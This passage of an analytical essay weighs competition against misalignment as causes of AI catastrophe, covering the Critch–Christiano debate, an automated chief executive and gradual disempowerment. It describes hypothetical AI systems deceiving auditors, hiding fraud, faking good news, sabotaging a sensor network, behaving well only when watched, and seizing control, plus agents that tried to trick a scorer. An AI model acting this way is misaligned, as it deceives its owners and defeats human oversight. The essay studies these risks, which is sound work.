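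Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies will not be enough, because competition will keep pushing the rest in the same direction. But he thinks this explanation is compatible with one that focuses on the machines, and compares the two to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body. The remedy under the first explanation is to reduce competitive pressure, and under the second it is to give every system a strong preference against harming humanity. Critch considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

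### Christiano's answer

Christiano told Critch that every machine in his own story is misaligned. Each one looks for a plan whose outcome people will judge to be good in hindsight, and together they succeed in producing a world that looks good in hindsight. No machine in the story tries to help people but fails because of how it interacts with the others.

Christiano cites the systems' individual decisions as evidence that misalignment causes the disaster. To hide the Ponzi scheme, for example, a system compares possible financial statements and picks one that will deflect the auditor, although it can predict that the client would object. Hiding the scheme takes several systems, but people could prevent it by changing what those systems are trying to do, so the number of systems is not evidence that competition is to blame.

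Christiano told Critch that the story doesn't highlight misalignment or anything else as the single cause, and that a competent world government, for instance, might also have prevented the ending. He has said elsewhere that competitive pressure to develop AI "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem". He explained that if everyone's property were completely secure, people worried about AI could keep to their own land and resources and ignore it.

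### Removing one cause at a time

If every AI system in the 2021 story tried to do what its operator wanted, but firms and countries competed as hard as before, factories would still go up in empty countryside and generals would still command drones they didn't understand. But the financial adviser would warn its client about the Ponzi scheme, and the systems that build the sensor network would repair its weaknesses instead of planting new ones. If someone asked a watchdog what a factory was for, it would explain as well as it could. No system would try to fill the records with fake good news, so the story's ending wouldn't happen.

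Aligned AI could still lead to other disasters. Governments might order their aligned systems to fight a war, and Christiano agrees that AI creates or worsens many existential risks besides misalignment. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a future in which more and more people have obedient AI systems that can improve themselves. Eventually someone tells their system to hide, build its own factories, perhaps underground, and take over. Alignment doesn't prevent this, because the system is doing exactly what its operator wants. Rivalry between firms might spread such systems faster, but the immediate danger is that so many people have one.

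Christiano thinks intent alignment would be enough to prevent the Production Web. One reader added that people with aligned systems could ask those systems to design ways of cooperating. Carl Shulman made a similar point and thought the more important coordination problems arise earlier, between the humans developing AI.

In a world with one government, where no firm gained by deploying AI first, systems as misaligned as those in the story would still cheat whenever they expected to get away with it. But when experts stopped understanding the factories, the government could leave them idle for ten years without fearing an invasion, and it would not need an automated army.

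Ending competition would make the disaster much less likely, though still possible. People would still want new homes and better products, and Christiano expects many customers to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that seem to do a good job and pass the best audits available. A world government that saw only good results might therefore also hand over control to AI, though more slowly. People would have more time to solve alignment, but they would still have to do that work.

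Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed both stories for the *Alignment Newsletter*, wrote that neither would seem very plausible if people eliminated either the misalignment or the failure to coordinate, or made it much less severe. Shulman argued that competition is the main reason people would give inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He thought reasonably good alignment between each system and its owner would remove most of the risk.

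If a disaster requires both misalignment and competition, it makes little sense to ask which one caused it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody finds a competitive way to align AI, and a 60% chance that, in that case, rivalry leads people to deploy unaligned AI anyway. The risk of disaster is then 30%. Halving either probability reduces the risk to 15%, so it is better to work on whichever is easier to halve.

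The two probabilities also affect each other. Less rivalry gives researchers more time, which might cut the chance of failing to align AI from 50% to 40%. If the chance of reckless deployment also falls to 30%, the risk is 12%. Better alignment research can weaken the effect of rivalry by lowering the alignment tax.

Shah guessed that one more technical researcher would do more good working on alignment than on coordination, but he thought the researcher's own interest in each topic mattered more than this difference. Critch enthusiastically agreed that interest mattered more. He complained that almost everyone worried about existential risk worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation, though he was not asking Christiano to stop working on alignment. He also put the chance that a single AI power takes over the world this century at no more than about 3%, well below his estimate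 for a gradual loss of control between competing cultures.

### The automated chief executive

Critch and Christiano addressed their central disagreement most directly when they discussed a company run by an automated chief executive. In Critch's example, the executive and its board hold regular "alignment check-ins", at which the board corrects decisions it doesn't like. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board increasingly tells the executive to act without them. Even if the executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law, Critch suggests.

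Critch considers this executive highly but not perfectly aligned. It does what the board tells it, and the board gives a bad instruction only because other boards are doing the same, so he attributes the failure to the bargaining between the boards.

Christiano called the executive a "paradigm example of being misaligned". It keeps the board happy from one decision to the next while moving further and further from what the board really wants. He thought this was just what would happen if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies deployed existing methods in this setting. He compared the executive to someone who takes your things and won't give them back unless you check on them every day, which is worse than being slightly unhelpful.

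### How much of the dispute is about a word

Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and he thinks it is dangerous to round a number near 1 up to 1. If each decision has a 99.99% chance of keeping a company on course, the chance that 10,000 decisions all do so is 37%. For a million decisions, it is practically zero.

Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he still considered these systems very poorly aligned. In his view, they know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care. He also questioned whether small errors add up in this way. An AI executive that was trying to help would look for its own mistakes and correct them, so a bad decision need not keep doing damage for months. Critch suspected that Christiano believed something like this, but doubted that systems would correct themselves so reliably.

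Critch's example could describe two different executives. One wants to help but doesn't know everything the board cares about, so it makes worse decisions without check-ins. By Christiano's 2018 definition it is aligned, like the assistant that buys apples for someone who wanted oranges. The other knows what the board wants and acts on it only when the board is watching. Critch and Christiano could agree on every fact about both executives and still disagree about whether to call the first one slightly misaligned, so that part of their dispute is about what "misaligned" means.

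But the first executive doesn't easily lead to the Production Web. Christiano asked why an executive that wanted to help wouldn't sit down with the board and explain where things were heading. An aligned company could automate everything and trade as fast as its rivals, then give the proceeds to its shareholders. He asked when it would stop doing so and what it would gain by stopping. Critch answered that the board has already told the executive to act too quickly for such conversations. That speed explains why the executive makes mistakes, but not why it never mentions that the air is running out.

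Another reader gave a better reason why shareholders might suffer. Companies try to raise the value of their shares, which doesn't always benefit the people who own them. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining another company whose shares they also own. An executive that faithfully followed instructions to maximise the share price could do both. This supports Critch, because shareholders might all prefer cleaner companies but lose money if only their company cleans up. It also supports Christiano, because an executive trying to give its shareholders what they want would tell them about the poison.

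A commenter suggested that the real disagreement might be about how much effort check-ins take. If one team could do a check-in in a couple of days, the executive would be only slightly misaligned, as Critch says. If it took a large part of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano would be right to call this a central case of misalignment. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to get much harder as AI improves, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but still become too slow to be practical for a company.

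Whether competition or misalignment causes the disaster is a factual question about the alignment tax, and the answer affects what would help. If check-ins are easy but rivals skip them, a rule requiring every company to hold them could work. If check-ins are extremely difficult because nobody can tell what the system is doing, the rule would impose a far greater burden, and a better way to align the system would be more valuable. The 2021 story is closer to the second case, since people in it check constantly and the checks still stop working.

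### Whether caring about people costs too much to compete

Critch also worried that companies and cultures that want only to acquire more resources might outcompete those that spend some of theirs on human happiness, until nobody with human values has much influence. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. He said that if the average savings rate is 99% and his own is 95%, his share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

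The exact answer depends on what people save. Suppose they reinvest part of their income and it compounds continuously, so that wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate. When the economy grows by a factor *G*, Christiano's share is multiplied by

*G*^(0.95/0.99 − 1).

For *G* = 10,000 this is about 0.69, so he loses less than a third. The economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold to halve his share. Alternatively, suppose everyone's wealth doubles each period, after which people spend 1% of it on average and he spends 5%. The economy needs about 13.5 periods to grow 10,000-fold, and his share falls to (0.95/0.99)^13.5, or about 0.57. "About half" is close to the second answer but overstates the loss in the first, and a smaller loss strengthens his argument.

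The same formula shows what happens to someone whose wealth grows more slowly for any other reason:

| Growth rate compared with the average | Share kept after 10-fold growth | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 91% |
| 96% (saving 95% of income instead of 99%) | 91% | 69% |
| 90% | 79% | 40% |
| 50% | 32% | 1% |

If the economy grows tenfold during a three-year takeoff, someone who saves 95% of their income keeps 91% of their original share. So a society can spend a few percent of its income on keeping people safe and comfortable without falling far behind competitors, and can afford more each year as it gets richer. This is a strong reply to the claim that competition forces society to give up human values.

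This argument is a weaker reply to Critch's example of the board. Check-ins take time, and a company that waits for them may grow much more slowly. If they halve its growth rate, it keeps only 1% of its original share by the time its competitors have grown 10,000-fold. Even a race lasting a few months could include many doublings if takeoff is very fast.

The arithmetic also holds only if nobody takes anyone else's property. A country that keeps 91% of its share could still lose a war if its drones are one generation behind. Christiano recognised this, saying that taxes typically move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than the effect he had calculated, and that losses from war are usually larger still. Savings rates are therefore a poor guide to the military pressure that matters most in his own story.

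Christiano concluded that preserving human values is a very small burden unless it is hard to align a single system with a single owner. Critch thought coordination would itself be a large burden. He argued that a culture trying to gain influence would find it easiest to copy or invest in organisations that seek only power, and that those organisations would then cooperate with one another because they share simple goals.

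Christiano asked for an example. He imagined American and Chinese makers of the same product sharing their best ideas, and pointed out that an American firm that gave its ideas away would do worse than one that charged for them. Critch replied that two automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is possible, but it doesn't support the claim Critch's argument depends on, that the firms would cooperate better with each other than with the people they serve.

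### Whether competition makes AI more aligned

Critch expected large technology companies to work hard on making their systems do what the companies want, and thought extra researchers were more useful elsewhere. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment at the time, and that a field is hard to expand quickly once it becomes urgent. He also doubted that commercial incentives would make systems safe enough.

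Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition to release new models has given companies powerful reasons to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but customers can't penalise companies for faults they don't notice, such as the undetected fraud in the 2021 story.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* is about systems that try to perform well only in ways people can check, which is close to the misalignment in Christiano's story. It describes four ways such systems could cause harm, which it says account for most of the risk from misalignment without secret scheming. The main near-term worry is that they would fail to guide further AI development safely. They might also develop more coordinated, long-term goals after deployment, for example by influencing one another through shared context.

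The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are some evidence that competition hasn't removed this kind of motive. They came from a leading developer and were mainly trying to learn how to trick a scorer. Rinehart could still be right that competition has made AI better aligned on average.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed a broader version of Critch's concern. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without a sudden jump in AI abilities or a coordinated bid for power by AI systems. They use "alignment" to describe how far economies, cultures and states, as well as machines, give people what they want.

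In their account, people keep economies and states aligned with human interests in two ways. They do it deliberately, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy. They also do it without trying, because economies and states need human work and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work, people lose much of the income that gives them influence as customers, and governments lose a reason to listen to them.

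A government's finances show how this might happen. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from workers, and a general strike halves their output. It loses 40% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If it gets only 5% from workers and the rest from automated companies, the same strike costs it 2.5%.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, as firms with strict human oversight lose to firms that hand more decisions to AI. As companies get richer, they can influence politicians and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs. People also have less reason to train for work that they expect AI to take over, so employers need AI even sooner.

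The result could be "relative" or "absolute" disempowerment, and neither requires machines to seize the cameras. In the relative case, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of an economy that mostly serves AI operations. This resembles the middle of Christiano's story, where people have beautiful homes and the factories mainly make parts for other factories. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

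Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". Their argument is strongest for people who live mainly on their wages. When a company buys an AI to replace a driver, the driver loses both income and bargaining power, even if the AI is aligned and obeys the company perfectly.

It is harder to explain how everyone, including the owners, could lose power. Christiano's question about shareholders applies here too. If AI systems buy up farmland on behalf of people who want to eat, those people can tell the systems to grow food. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI work may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and cite Christiano's 2019 account in support. But an aligned system would help its owner understand what it was doing, so their argument works only if the systems are somewhat misaligned or the owners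 stop paying attention. Competition could cause that inattention, as it does with Critch's board.

Later work on risk has adopted the idea that no single agent is to blame. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single defining event. In its example, AI takes over paid work until people can't afford to live. It suggests managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. These measures would help a driver who lost work to AI, but they would do nothing about deliberate weaknesses in a sensor network.

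### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out how people respond. His examples are the work of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. He argues that in both, every feedback makes the danger worse. Job losses reduce people's power, which leads to more job losses, and nobody organises effectively to stop it. He finds this unlikely because history is full of conflicts over new technology, and people can refuse to use an invention that already exists.

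This is a fair criticism, although Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their wealth to weaken opposition. That might work, but companies don't always win, and a million job losses are harder to ignore when they happen in one year instead of over thirty.

The objection also applies to Christiano's story. Its people are frightened, pass laws and negotiate treaties, but nobody strikes or smashes a factory. Christiano's explanation is that life keeps getting better for most of them. In the Production Web story, cheap goods and generous retirement packages play a similar role. Both stories would be less convincing if automation made many people poorer before it made anyone powerless.

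Jedlička still thinks people are at risk, because the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity". His example is a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. An AI race could work the same way if it is an assurance game, because expecting a rival to continue is then reason enough to continue.

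Resistance could also make competition more dangerous. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political systems. If protests stopped automation in one country but not in another, the first would risk falling behind, which is what people in Christiano's story fear most. Protesters would then have to persuade their government to accept that risk, or find allies in the rival country who could stop automation there too.
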